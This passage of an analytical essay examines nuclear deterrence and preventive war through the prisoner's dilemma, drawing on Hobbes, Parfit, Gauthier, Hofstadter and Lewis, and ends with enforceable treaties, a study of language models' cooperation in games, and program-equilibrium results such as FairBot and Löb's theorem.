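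The threat of retaliation does not change this, in his view, because self-regarding people would not carry it out. He imagines that a Soviet attack has destroyed New York, Chicago and Los Angeles, and the commander of an American submarine is ordered to fire missiles that will kill thirty million people. Firing them would save nobody, and there is no later round in which a reputation for toughness could help. The commander therefore has no reason to fire, and if the Soviets understand this, the submarine does not deter them.

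Yet neither side attacked, even when the odds looked good. By September 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the United States had about ten times as many intercontinental missiles as the Soviet Union, and American intelligence estimated that only four of the Soviet missiles worked. During that year's crisis over Berlin, the White House adviser Carl Kaysen drew up a plan for a first strike on Soviet nuclear forces, which the government rejected even as a contingency. That September, Schelling ran war games for American officials and strategists and could not provoke either team into using nuclear weapons. Field concludes that people are inhibited from striking first and feel an urge to retaliate even when it is useless, and that both tendencies are partly products of evolution. He attributes the success of deterrence to human nature rather than to complete rationality.

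The events of 1961 support this less than they seem to. Kaysen estimated that five to thirteen million Americans might die even if the plan worked, and warned that a few large bombs could wipe out New York and Chicago. A president who cared only about American lives could have rejected the plan on those figures if he did not think a Soviet attack was likely.

### Zagare's sequential game

Zagare quotes Poundstone, on whose book Field relies, as doubting that von Neumann or anyone else around 1950 explicitly saw the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma. Poundstone thought a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, was more plausible. The prisoner's dilemma also offers no advantage for moving first, so it cannot explain the hurry. Zagare, who like Field is guessing at von Neumann's thinking, suggests that if he had any game in mind, it was probably *chicken*. It has the same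 ranking of outcomes as the prisoner's dilemma, except that war is worse for each side than giving in. A state that has already been attacked does better not to fight back, so whoever strikes first wins. Field rejects chicken because it usually models intimidation, and von Neumann wanted to bomb the Soviets, not frighten them.

Zagare's alternative model is of more lasting interest. Two states choose at the same time whether to wait or attack, with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma: 4 for victory, 3 for peace, 2 for war and 1 for defeat. If only one attacks, the other decides whether to retaliate. A rational victim retaliates, because doing so turns defeat into war and raises its payoff from 1 to 2. The lone attacker therefore gets 2 instead of the 4 for victory. Given this response, the first choice has the following payoffs.

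| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **A attacks** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Attack is no longer dominant. Both states can wait in equilibrium while intending to retaliate if attacked. This equilibrium is *subgame perfect*, which means that neither side relies on a threat it would not want to carry out. Mutual attack is another subgame-perfect equilibrium, but both states prefer peace. Waiting is also the safer choice, because it gives A a higher payoff if B waits and the same payoff if B attacks.

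That result depends on the strong assumption that war is equally bad for both sides, whoever starts it. If the side that strikes first instead gets 2.5 from the war and the side that retaliates gets 1.5, a state that expects an attack should attack as well, and the game becomes a stag hunt. If the first striker gets more than 3, the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. The model therefore yields stable peace only where a first strike brings little or no advantage.

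The victim must also be able to retaliate. Zagare answers this with a version of the game in which neither side is sure that the other would or could retaliate. He and Marc Kilgour found three equilibria in it that are compatible with peace, including one that always preserves peace whatever the players' real preferences. He does not argue that this makes deterrence robust or nearly certain.

A simple calculation suggests how likely retaliation must be to deter an attack. Let *r* be the chance of retaliation, and let the payoffs again measure strength of preference. Attacking a state that waits is worth 4 − 2*r* on average and peace is worth 3, so peace is at least as good if *r* is one half or more. But these payoffs greatly understate how bad nuclear war is. If war is worth −100 and defeat −101, attacking is worth 4 − 104*r*, which is better than peace only if the chance of retaliation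 is below about 1 per cent.

Finally, the victim must want to retaliate, and this is where the two scholars mainly disagree. Field's submarine commander would rather do nothing, which is how a player in chicken ranks the options. Zagare correctly points out that Field cannot combine this with a prisoner's dilemma, where fighting back is better than defeat, but the correction does not remove the danger. If victims would rather not retaliate, an attacker can win without being punished, and Zagare accepts that Field's reasoning is correct for chicken. We cannot use a game to determine what the survivors of a nuclear attack would want, because the modeler has to assume their preferences at the start.

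### The closing window

The end of the American monopoly explains the advice to attack better than the prisoner's dilemma does. A state that is losing its lead has good reason to act soon. An ultimatum is pointless in a prisoner's dilemma, but it makes sense for such a state, because the motive for war disappears if the rival gives up its weapons programme and admits inspectors. Groves, Laurence and Russell all wanted to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, and so did von Neumann in the first years after the war. Russell dropped his policy when circumstances changed. Blitz describes how, after both sides had tested hydrogen bombs, Russell came to see the arms race itself as the main obstacle to peace.

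If a war in ten years would kill ten times as many people as a war now, attacking now reduces expected deaths only if the chance of the later war is above 10 per cent. That threshold rises to 50 per cent if the later war would be only twice as deadly. Von Neumann was certain the later war would come, so by his reasoning attacking now would reduce expected deaths in either case.

But an early war would have been terrible too, especially for America's allies. The strategists Russell consulted told him neither air power nor atomic bombs could then stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. War would have destroyed much of what the two sides were fighting over, which makes a preventive attack harder to justify under Powell's condition.

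The forecasts behind the argument were also poor. According to Russell's letter of May 1948, the same strategists advised waiting a few years because they expected that the West would be stronger by then and the Soviets would still have no bomb. The Soviets tested one about fifteen months later. Russell wrote in another article that year that the best outcome would be a lasting division of the world into two blocs. He thought this unlikely, but it is roughly what happened. The American diplomat George Kennan had made a better forecast in 1947. He argued that Soviet leaders felt no need to hurry because they believed communism was bound to win eventually, so patient containment could hold them back.

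The window does not fully explain the calls for an attack, which continued in 1950, 1953, 1954 and 1961, when the Soviets already had the bomb. A shrinking American lead could explain these later calls, but that explanation would fit almost any year of the period.

A closing window also does not explain why two presidents refused to strike. Their reasons seem to have been both practical and moral. Blitz quotes NSC-68, the main American strategy paper of 1950, which warned that responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" and that victory would do little to settle the conflict of ideologies. In a 1954 Gallup poll, only 13 per cent of the public wanted to go to war while the United States still had the advantage in nuclear weapons. This reluctance looks like the inhibition Field describes, although it is not irrational if the payoffs include a leader's conscience.

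### Second strikes and the problem of revenge

Schelling wanted both sides to have a second-strike capability, so that neither would gain by striking first or have to fear that the other would. This required keeping the weapons safe while leaving the cities exposed. Missile submarines, which the US Navy first deployed in 1960, suited this purpose well. They were very hard to find, and their missiles were too inaccurate to destroy an enemy's missiles in a surprise attack, so they could be used for little except hitting cities.

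A country can therefore put itself in danger by becoming too strong. Schelling and others argued that Moscow might be more tempted to fire first if Soviet forces became more vulnerable. According to Field, Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, came to a similar view. He and Kennedy decided that the United States only needed to be able to absorb a Soviet attack and still destroy a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. They limited the land-based missile force to 1,054, although the Strategic Air Command had pressed for 10,000.

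In *Deterrence*, Amadae (2015) holds that any trace of a prisoner's dilemma disappeared in the late 1960s, once both countries had forces that could survive a first strike. This still left the submarine commander's problem of why anyone would retaliate after deterrence had failed.

Rigid plans were one way to make the threat believable. The American war plan that took effect in 1961 left little to decide in a crisis. Under its largest option, the United States would have fired 3,423 weapons and killed an estimated 285 million people in the Soviet Union and China. Field thinks a shooting incident in Berlin could have set the plan in motion. A government bound to such a plan is more likely to carry out its threat, but also more likely to start a war over a false alarm.

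Another approach was to give retaliation a purpose. From 1974, American policy provided for limited strikes that would leave other targets under threat, and for attacks on whatever the Soviet Union would need to recover after the war. President Carter went further in 1980 and directed the country to prepare to fight a long nuclear war. Amadae connects this to Carter's reputation for moral scruple, since nobody could believe he would order the killing of millions for no reason. But a force that can destroy an enemy's weapons can also be used to strike first. When the United States turned to targeting enemy weapons in the early 1960s, advocates of attack gained a new argument.

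Schelling also noted that it does not always help a leader "to be, or to be believed to be, fully rational". Zagare objects that this treats the same leaders as rational when others deter them and irrational when they deter others. Field adds that if each side believes that it alone is rational, they cannot both be right. These objections are much weaker if each side is unsure whether the other is rational. Two rational governments could each see a 5 per cent chance that the other would retaliate out of anger, duty or standing orders. Both estimates could be reasonable even if they were wrong, and with a payoff of −100 for war, a 5 per cent chance is several times what is needed to deter an attack. Deterrence fails if a leader becomes convinced that a first strike would leave nobody able to order retaliation.

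### What the record can show

Pre-emptive wars are very rare. In a 1995 article, the political scientist Dan Reiter counted only three pre-emptive wars between states since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War, and Israel's war of 1967. Even these are open to argument, because German aims in 1914 and Egyptian intentions in 1967 are disputed.

Preventive wars are harder to count, because almost any government that starts a war can point to something it feared. The Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a report for the US Defense Department, disputes the view of many political scientists that both kinds of war are rare. It suggests that people forget examples because they dislike admitting that dictators feared their neighbours or that democracies planned to start wars. Definitions also vary. According to the report, a 1956 book by Alfred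 Vagts calls virtually every case preventive, while Richard Tuck's *The Rights of War and Peace* calls the same cases pre-emptive.

A low count does not prove that the danger is small, either, because governments that fear a surprise attack disperse their bombers, build submarines and install hotlines. The record shows how often mutual fear leads to war when states take such precautions, and it may understate the risk for states that do not.

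The long nuclear peace has similar limits as evidence. In 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within ten years a "mathematical certainty" unless there was massive disarmament. He and von Neumann were both wrong, but the peace is strong evidence only against a high risk of war. It counts heavily against a risk of 10 per cent a year and hardly at all against 1 per cent. The first Soviet test and the end of the Soviet Union were 42 years apart. The chance of getting through that period without nuclear war would have been about 66 per cent if the risk was 1 per cent a year throughout, about 12 per cent if it was 5 per cent, and about 1 per cent if it was 10 per cent.

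The peace as a whole is also not enough to choose between Field and Zagare, since inhibition and rational deterrence would both have produced it. The years before 1949 are more informative because the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons with which to answer an American attack, and the United States still held back. Mutual nuclear deterrence cannot explain that restraint. The United States may have held back because the Soviet army could overrun Western Europe, because it was reluctant to kill millions of people who had not attacked, or both.

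## Is defection really the rational choice?

Before 1949 the United States could have attacked the Soviet Union without risking a nuclear reply. If the two countries were in a prisoner's dilemma, the dominance argument implies that not attacking was a mistake, even if it was admirable. Philosophers were disputing arguments of this kind about three centuries before the first payoff table.

In the chapter of *Leviathan* that Standard Ebooks titles *Of Other Laws of Nature*, Hobbes has a character called the Foole argue for betrayal. The Foole admits that people make promises and that breaking one is injustice. But he asks whether injustice might sometimes be reasonable, since reason directs each person towards his own good. He thinks the case is strongest when betrayal would make the winner too powerful for anyone to punish, as when someone seizes a kingdom.

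Hobbes replies that a lucky result doesn't make a reckless act wise. Where there is no government, nobody can survive without allies, and no alliance will knowingly accept a person who thinks it reasonable to cheat his friends. A traitor can survive only through other people's mistakes, which he can't rely on. A rebel who seizes a kingdom could not reasonably have expected to succeed, and others learn from his success to overthrow him in the same way.

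In this reply, Hobbes accepts the Foole's view that reason serves one's own good, and argues only that betrayal serves it badly. He excludes mutual promises where neither side has any assurance that the other will perform, because "such promises are no covenants". He defends keeping a promise only when the other party has already performed or some power can enforce it. The farmer whose neighbour has already helped with his harvest therefore has a reason to help in return, but the argument does not cover two states that must choose at the same moment with no power above them.

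### The argument and its assumptions

Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, treats Hobbes's state of nature as a prisoner's dilemma and explains why each person in it would refuse to give up the use of force. The argument follows, with an assumption about payoffs made explicit.

1. Each player's payoffs reflect everything that player cares about.
2. Whatever the other player does, defecting brings the higher payoff.
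3. The players choose independently.
4. A rational agent takes the action with the highest expected payoff.

Therefore each player should defect. This conclusion is unwelcome because both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but the argument doesn't depend on that preference. Since the players act independently, they can't make binding agreements. Neither can force the other to cooperate, and neither can bind itself in advance, as Odysseus did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast.

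Rejecting the claims about payoffs means denying that the players are in a prisoner's dilemma. A president who would rather live beside a peaceful rival than destroy it is in a stag hunt, and may be right to wait. The harder philosophical disputes are about whether the players' choices are independent and what it means to choose rationally.

### Theories that defeat themselves

One objection is that a theory of rational choice cannot be right if everyone who follows it ends up worse off. Derek Parfit examined this objection in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He called a theory directly collectively self-defeating if, when everyone successfully follows it, each person's aims are achieved less well than if nobody had followed it. The theory that each person should do whatever is best for himself fits this description, because two players who follow it get 2 each, while two who ignore it get 3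 each.

Parfit nevertheless denied that this refutes the theory. It is about what each individual has reason to do, and each individual does gain by following it. Each player's poor result comes from the other's choice, which that player cannot control. Parfit thought the same defect was a more serious problem for common-sense morality, under which parents should put their own children first. Suppose each of two parents can save either their own child from some harm or the other's child from a greater one. If both put their own child first, both children suffer the greater harm. Parfit thought a morality ought to succeed when everyone follows it, because people hold it in common.

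His distinction seems right, so we cannot conclude that either side chose badly just because both lose by fighting. The losses do give both sides a strong reason to change the situation before they face that choice.

Parfit also accepted that self-interest could favour becoming trustworthy, since someone who never breaks a promise may receive offers that nobody would make to a person known to keep promises only when it benefits them. But he held that keeping a particular promise could still be irrational if it left the person worse off, and David Gauthier disagreed.

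### Gauthier's constrained maximizers

Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) compares two kinds of agent. A *straightforward maximizer* keeps an agreement only if doing so benefits her at the time. A *constrained maximizer* keeps an agreement with people she expects to keep it too, even when she could gain by cheating them. In the definition that Mintoff quotes, she estimates how likely the others are to cooperate, and cooperates only if she expects to do better than she would if nobody did. With the payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 1, she cooperates if her partner is more likely than not to do the same.

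Which kind of agent does better depends on how well people can recognise each other's dispositions. Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions imperfectly but better than by guessing. Koons (1994) explains that a real constrained maximizer is then more likely to be taken for one.

Gauthier rescaled the payoffs so that exploiting a cooperator is worth 1 and being exploited is worth 0. Let *u″* be the payoff from mutual cooperation and *u′* the payoff from mutual defection, so that 1 > *u″* > *u′* > 0. Three probabilities also matter:

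- *r* is the chance that a randomly chosen partner is a constrained maximizer.
- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate.
- *q* is the chance that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward one will misjudge him and be exploited.

In all other meetings both sides defect and get *u′*. The two kinds of agent can then expect the following payoffs.

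- Constrained maximizer: *u′* + *rp*(*u″* − *u′*) − (1 − *r*)*qu′*
- Straightforward maximizer: *u′* + *rq*(1 − *u′*)

The constrained maximizer gains when she finds a partner like herself and loses when a cheat deceives her. The straightforward maximizer gains only by deceiving. Subtracting *u′* from both lines and dividing by *rq*(*u″* − *u′*) shows that constraint pays when

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u′*)/(*u″* − *u′*) + (1 − *r*)*u′*/[*r*(*u″* − *u′*)]

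The payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 1 become 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 on this scale, and the condition simplifies to *p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*. If half the population are constrained maximizers, they must recognise each other more than three times as often as straightforward maximizers exploit them. Suppose they recognise each other in 60 per cent of their meetings, and straightforward maximizers exploit them in 15 per cent of theirs. In the original units, constrained maximizers then average 2.225 and straightforward maximizers 2.15. If *q* rises to 25 per cent, the averages become 2.175 and 2.25, so straightforward maximizers do better.

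The condition is much harder to meet when being exploited means ruin. The table gives the value that *p*/*q* must exceed when the exploited player's payoff is 1, as before, and when it is −10.

| Share of constrained maximizers | Exploited player gets 1 | Exploited player gets −10 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 3 | 14 |
| 10% | 11 | 110 |

The formula leaves out the case where a constrained maximizer cooperates with another who has misjudged her and defects. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen 1994) adds this case to the model and then raises the deeper objection that the argument may apply only to one rational actor entering a population of people who follow fixed rules. If everyone is choosing a disposition, *r* depends on what they all choose. With the 60 and 15 per cent used above, constraint is the better choice only if more than a third of the population has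 already adopted it. Choosing a disposition is then a stag hunt, and in a population of cheats no one has a reason to be the first to change.

### From a good disposition to a good act

Even if constraint benefits the agent, Gauthier has to show that the constrained act is rational. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* separates the claim that it is rational to acquire the disposition from the claim that, once someone has it, it is rational to act on it towards others who share it. Critics can accept the first claim and reject the second. For example, it might be rational to take a drug that makes one honest, even though every honest act afterwards might be irrational.

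Parfit (2001) pressed the objection in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* with a story in which you and I live on a desert island and can read each other's dispositions. You threaten to explode a bomb whenever I disobey you, hoping to make me your slave. My only way to stay free is to become someone who ignores threats, so I do. Then, in a momentary lapse, you threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut, and I know you will do it. If it is always rational to act on a beneficial disposition, I ought to keep the coconut, even though we will both die.

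Parfit reports that Gauthier once accepted that conclusion but later revised his view. Gauthier's revised view is that an agent should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never adopted the plan.

The revision matters for nuclear deterrence. Amadae points out that theorists saw the same paradox in deterrence and in the prisoner's dilemma, since both involve promising to do something that will serve no purpose when the time comes. Gauthier had argued in 1984 that if it was rational to adopt the intention to retaliate, it was rational to retaliate after deterrence had failed. Field's submarine commander would then have a reason to fire. Under the revised account, he would have no such reason if he thinks a war of revenge is worse than defeat, because firing would leave his country worse off than if it had never made the threat. Keeping a peace agreement is still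 rational, since it yields 3 and having no agreement would have yielded 2. The revised account is easier to believe and still supports promises, but it no longer supports deterrent threats like this one.

### Reasoning that two players share

Another argument for cooperation doesn't depend on promises or reading faces. For his June 1983 column in *Scientific American*, Douglas Hofstadter wrote to twenty friends and asked each to choose, without consulting anyone, whether to cooperate or defect in a game against all the others. In each pairing, two cooperators would get $3 each and two defectors $1 each. If only one player defected, the defector would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. If all twenty cooperated, each would receive a total of $57, and if all defected, each would receive $19.

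Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, argued that if reason alone settles the matter, every rational player must reach the same answer, just as two schoolchildren working separately who correctly divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. So either everyone cooperates or everyone defects, and each player prefers that everyone cooperate. He called players who reason this way, and who rely on one another to do so, *superrational*. In his view, they should cooperate even if the other players' answers are already sealed in envelopes, because the same reasoning produced those answers, even though their own choices can't change them.

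Fourteen of the twenty defected. One of them, Sidney Nagel, had lost sleep looking for a way to justify cooperating but kept coming back to the fact that his choice would not affect anyone else's. Hofstadter himself grants that a player who regards the choices as independent should defect.

Hofstadter's argument also has a gap. Even if all rational players reach the same answer, that answer need not be cooperation, and if the dominance argument is sound, they will all defect. He selects cooperation because each player would do better if everyone chose it, but that doesn't show that cooperation is the rational choice.

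In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) states the idea more precisely, without requiring certainty that the players will make the same choice. In Newcomb's problem, a person may take either a closed box alone or both that box and another that she can see contains $1,000. The closed box contains either $1 million or nothing. A reliable predictor has put the million there only if it predicted that she would leave the $1,000. Whatever the closed box contains, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more than taking it alone, yet people who take only the closed box usually leave with a million.

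Lewis replaces the predictor in Newcomb's problem with another prisoner. Each prisoner can take a thousand dollars, and each gets a million only if the other doesn't take the thousand. The best way to predict someone's choice is to put a replica of that person in the same position, and a fellow prisoner is a rough replica. Each prisoner's choice is therefore evidence of what the other will do, although neither choice affects the other.

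An agent who treats her own choice as evidence of the other player's can have reason to cooperate even if the other player is not a very good replica of her. Suppose the payoffs are again 4, 3, 2 and 1, and let *m* be the chance that the two choices match.

- Cooperating is worth 3*m* + 1(1 − *m*), or 1 + 2*m*.
- Defecting is worth 2*m* + 4(1 − *m*), or 4 − 2*m*.

Cooperating is better when *m*, the chance of a match, is above 3/4. Lewis's general threshold is (1 + *k*)/2, where *k* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. With his own sums, the threshold is only 50.05 per cent. It is higher in the armed version because the gain from attacking is half as large as the gain from the other side's restraint. If being caught unprepared is worth −10, *m* must exceed 14/15, or about 93 per cent, for cooperating to be better.

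Lewis himself would defect no matter how alike the prisoners were. His choice doesn't affect whether the other prisoner cooperates, and either way he gets a thousand dollars more by defecting. He judges an act by what it causes, while a prisoner who cooperates because the two are alike treats the act as evidence of what the other will do. Philosophers call these approaches *causal* and *evidential* decision theory, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both still have committed supporters.

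Similarity between players can also spread fear. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf proposed a game in which each of twenty people may press a button for a guaranteed $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Everyone holding back is an equilibrium, as peace is in a stag hunt. But a player who wavers slightly may take that as a sign that the others are wavering too. If each of the other nineteen is less than about 89 per cent likely to hold back, pressing is the better bet. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt" and thought that clever people would fall into it fastest.

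### Does the argument change the game?

Ken Binmore thinks all such arguments repeat the mistake his mother made when he misbehaved and she asked what would happen if everybody behaved like that. His silent answer, he writes in *Why all the fuss?* (Binmore, 2015), was "I am not everybody; I am just me." He finds the same error in Kant, and in Spinoza's claim that if reason recommended treachery to one man in danger of death, it would recommend it to all men.

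He objects that the case of identical twins changes the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player can choose either action whatever the other does, so there are four possible outcomes. If twins are bound to choose alike, only two of these can occur, and each twin is simply choosing between 3 and 2. The choice of 3 is obvious, but it does not show that cooperation is rational in the prisoner's dilemma.

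In *Why do people cooperate?*, Binmore (2006) also argues that cooperation feels right to so many people because they bring to a single game the habits they learned in repeated dealings, where others punish cheats. The anthropologist Jean Ensminger described an experiment on contributions to a common fund to her research assistants among the Orma, a people of East Africa. They recognised it at once as *harambee*, their villages' system of collecting money for projects such as schools. Villagers who shirk a real *harambee* face penalties, but nobody could punish shirkers in the experiment.

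The objection that the game has been changed applies to perfect twins but not to Lewis's ordinary prisoners. If two players match 80 per cent of the time, all four outcomes can still occur, the payoffs are the same, and neither choice affects the other. Evidential and causal reasoners agree about every feature of that game but disagree about the fourth assumption in Mintoff's argument, because "expected payoff" can mean either the payoff a player would expect on learning their own choice or the payoff they expect that choice to cause.

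The philosopher Leslie (1991) defends the evidential side with an imaginary universe whose two halves match exactly. If I throw a stone at a bird, my double in the other half must throw one too. Leslie says that I "quasi-cause" his throw. This isn't true causation, but he thinks it works just as well for making sure something gets done. A causal reasoner can answer that I have learned about my double's throw without causing it. Leslie's argument also weakens as the double becomes less exact, because he will then only probably do what I do.

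For governments, the practical obstacle may matter more than the philosophical one. A state's own choice is evidence only if it adds to what the state already knows about its rival. If years of intelligence have given it a fair idea of how the rival will act, a last-minute decision to hold back should hardly change that estimate. A match rate above 75 per cent is also not enough if it arises only because both sides usually wait. The rival must be less likely to wait when the state attacks.

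### Opponents who are different, hidden or nearly disarmed

Hofstadter saw the Cold War as a contest between "opposing belief systems so similar as to be nearly interchangeable". Few governments see their enemies that way, but two sides with different aims can still reason alike. *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a hypothetical opponent that wants only paperclips and cares as little about human deaths as people care about paperclips. Humans would not want to spare it, but each side would still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The argument from similarity could apply even here if both sides made decisions in the same way.

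The superrationality argument fails when the players do not reason alike. Lewis notes that below his threshold, both theories of rationality favour defection. A superrational government that knows its rival relies on the dominance argument should therefore attack, if the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Gauthier's argument is less demanding, because a constrained maximizer needs only a partner who will keep faith, whatever that partner's aims or way of thinking. Hobbes's argument requires only that potential allies hear about the betrayal and judge the betrayer by it.

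Gauthier's argument is the one that suffers most when intentions are hidden. If nobody can tell the two dispositions apart, constrained maximizers cooperate with each other no more often than they fall for cheats, so *p*/*q* is at most 1. The condition always requires more than 1, because exploiting a cooperator pays better than cooperating with one. Binmore thinks people are in roughly this position. Game theorists call the contrary belief the "Transparent Disposition Fallacy", and he remarks that any newspaper is full of successful deceit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that countries may be easier to read than individuals because they sometimes have to deliberate in public. They do so more often about taxes than about first strikes, though. (Programs that can inspect each other's code would be a clearer exception.)

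The argument from similarity does not require a player to read a particular opponent, but it does require some reason to expect that both players will make the same choice. A player who has no such reason, and puts the chance at one half, should defect on either theory. Secrecy also weakens Hobbes's reply, since an attacker who stays hidden keeps its allies. Hobbes would answer that nobody can safely count on staying hidden, but that is a claim about the odds, and it may be false for a small act of sabotage.

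The Foole's favourite case was a betrayal that puts the winner beyond anyone's power, and a disarming first strike is the military version. When both sides can carry one out, the result of the first year lasts for good. At a discount factor of 0.9, this multiplies every payoff by ten and leaves the thresholds unchanged, so an evidential reasoner still needs a 75 per cent chance of a match, and constrained maximizers still need the same *p*/*q*. But the victim can no longer punish the attacker, so Hobbes's reply rests on the chance that the strike will fail and on the attacker's need for allies. Both considerations had some force before 1949, when Soviet troops could have overrun the Western Europeans whom the United States wanted as partners. They would do much less to restrain an attacker that had a reliable weapon and needed no allies.

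The argument from similarity barely applies when only one side can strike. Hofstadter's players face the same choice, but the Soviet Union had no atomic weapons in 1946 and so could not choose whether to use them. American restraint could be evidence of what Soviet leaders would do if they later had the same advantage, but this inference is a guess about different people in different circumstances.

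Gauthier's idea applies more directly to the commitment problem between a rising state and a declining one. In the earlier example, both preferred a permanent 60–40 split to war, but the rising state would gain by breaking the deal a year later. A constrained maximizer would keep the deal, because 8 is better than the 4.8 it would have got from war without one. For the declining state, attacking is worth 11.2, a deal that lasts is worth 12, and a deal that the rising state breaks after a year is worth at most 8.96. The declining state should therefore accept the split if it is at least 74 per cent sure that the rising state will keep its word. That is a lot of confidence to place in a rival, whose government may also have changed by then.

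## Binding promises and agents that can read each other

A state needs less trust in its rival if someone can enforce the rival's promises. Suppose an outside power can enforce a treaty between the two states in the prisoner's dilemma. If A alone promises to wait, B attacks and A gets 1. A therefore needs a conditional promise, which binds A only if B makes the same promise. If either state refuses to sign, neither is bound and both attack.

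| | B signs | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A signs** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **A refuses** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Signing is never worse than refusing, and it is better if the other side signs too, so neither state has to trust the other or guess what the other wants. Mutual refusal is still an equilibrium, because one signature alone achieves nothing.

### Who writes the treaty

Baliga and Sjöström show that a treaty of this kind can stop the cascade of fear. In the earlier example, every player attacked and expected a payoff between 0.1 and 0.2. Suppose an impartial mediator drafts a treaty that splits the prize equally and obliges both sides to wait if both sign. In one equilibrium, players of every type sign, even determined aggressors, because half the prize is worth 0.5 to them and mutual attack only about 0.2. If anyone refuses, both sides attack. That threat is credible because even the most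 reluctant player in the example would attack an opponent who was certain to attack. An aggressor might refuse to sign if some opponents were known pacifists.

The outcome can be worse if one side writes the treaty. Suppose A makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and war follows if B rejects it. With the costs used in the cascade, A would offer B only about 20 per cent of the prize, and B would always accept. War becomes possible when A is less sure how reluctant B is to fight. If private costs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.28, B will always accept 40 per cent. But if A's own private cost is zero, its best offer is 36 per cent, which B rejects one time in seven. Despite the risk of war, the lower offer raises A's expected payoff from 0.6 to about 0.606.

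Uncertainty about military strength is a harder problem. Baliga and Sjöström show that even with perfect enforcement, there may be no bargaining procedure that guarantees peace. Suppose each side loses the equivalent of 10 per cent of the prize by fighting, and B's chance of winning is 70 per cent if it is strong and 30 per cent if it is weak. A thinks there is a one-in-four chance that B is strong. A strong B will not accept less than 60 per cent of the prize. If B could get that much by claiming to be strong, a weak B would claim it too, and A would rather fight than concede so much to an opponent who is probably weak. Claiming strength must therefore carry some risk of war, to deter bluffing. By their formula, the overall risk of war in this example is at least 10 per cent.

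*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested enforceable agreements on six language models, which were told to maximise their own points in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In one condition, the models proposed and voted on contracts that transferred points according to the players' actions. For example, a contract that made a lone attacker give its victim 2 points would change the attacker's payoff from 4 to 2 and the victim's from 1 to 3, so waiting would become the dominant strategy. In another condition, the models could let a mediator choose their actions under published rules.

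On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates), the models averaged 0.07 with no such help, 0.59 when they played repeatedly, 0.70 with mediators and 0.80 with contracts. Enforcement in the experiment was perfect because the software transferred the points, but no court could collect damages from a state that had just disarmed everyone else.

### Programs that recognise their copies

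Agents without an enforcer might still make binding conditional promises if each could see how the other would decide. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. In a *program equilibrium*, neither player can gain by submitting a different program.

The simplest peaceful example is a program that waits if the opponent's code is identical to its own and attacks otherwise. If both players submit it, both programs wait and each player gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces an attack and gets at most 2, so neither player has a reason to switch.

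B's program reads A's, so A's choice of program affects what B does. A causal reasoner can therefore cooperate without treating its own choice as evidence about the other player's, as it would have to in Lewis's version of the prisoner's dilemma. Binmore would rightly say that this is no longer the prisoner's dilemma, because the players now choose programs instead of actions. But engineers might be able to change the game in this way, whereas nobody can turn two governments into identical twins.

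Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves are fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two of them will defect if their code differs by even a comment, which has no effect on what a program does. Two governments that relied on such programs would go to war even if both wanted peace, unless their code matched exactly. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of these programs to an "all-out war between incompatible cliques".

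### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues instead study a program called FairBot, which looks at what the opponent's code does rather than how it is written. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, for reasons explained below. This result is less obvious because each cooperates only after proving that the other will, so they might seem to wait for each other until both searches fail.

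1. Let M be the statement that both programs cooperate. If a proof of M existed, each program would find that the other cooperates, and would cooperate itself. M would then be true.
2. Anyone can verify step 1 by reading the two programs. The proof system can therefore prove the sentence "if M is provable, then M is true".
3. According to Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove this sentence about a statement can also prove the statement itself.
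4. So a proof of M exists, and both programs find it and cooperate.

The argument works for FairBots in different programming languages and for programs with limited time. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, prove that two such programs cooperate even if each considers only proofs up to a certain length, provided the limit is high enough. When they put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and academics, roughly 95 per cent guessed that the programs would defect.

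Critch and colleagues also examine a program that seems more cooperative, because it cooperates unless it can prove that the opponent will defect. Two of these defect against each other, because Löb's theorem makes the prediction of defection self-fulfilling. Each finds a proof that the other will defect, and so defects. Two institutions that cooperate by assuming the best of each other could therefore stop cooperating once they can read each other's internal records. Critch and colleagues could not establish what happens when one program of each kind meets the other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled that question with a proof checked by the software Lean. Governments should be slow to rely on such programs for peace if experts need years to work out how two programs of a few lines will interact.

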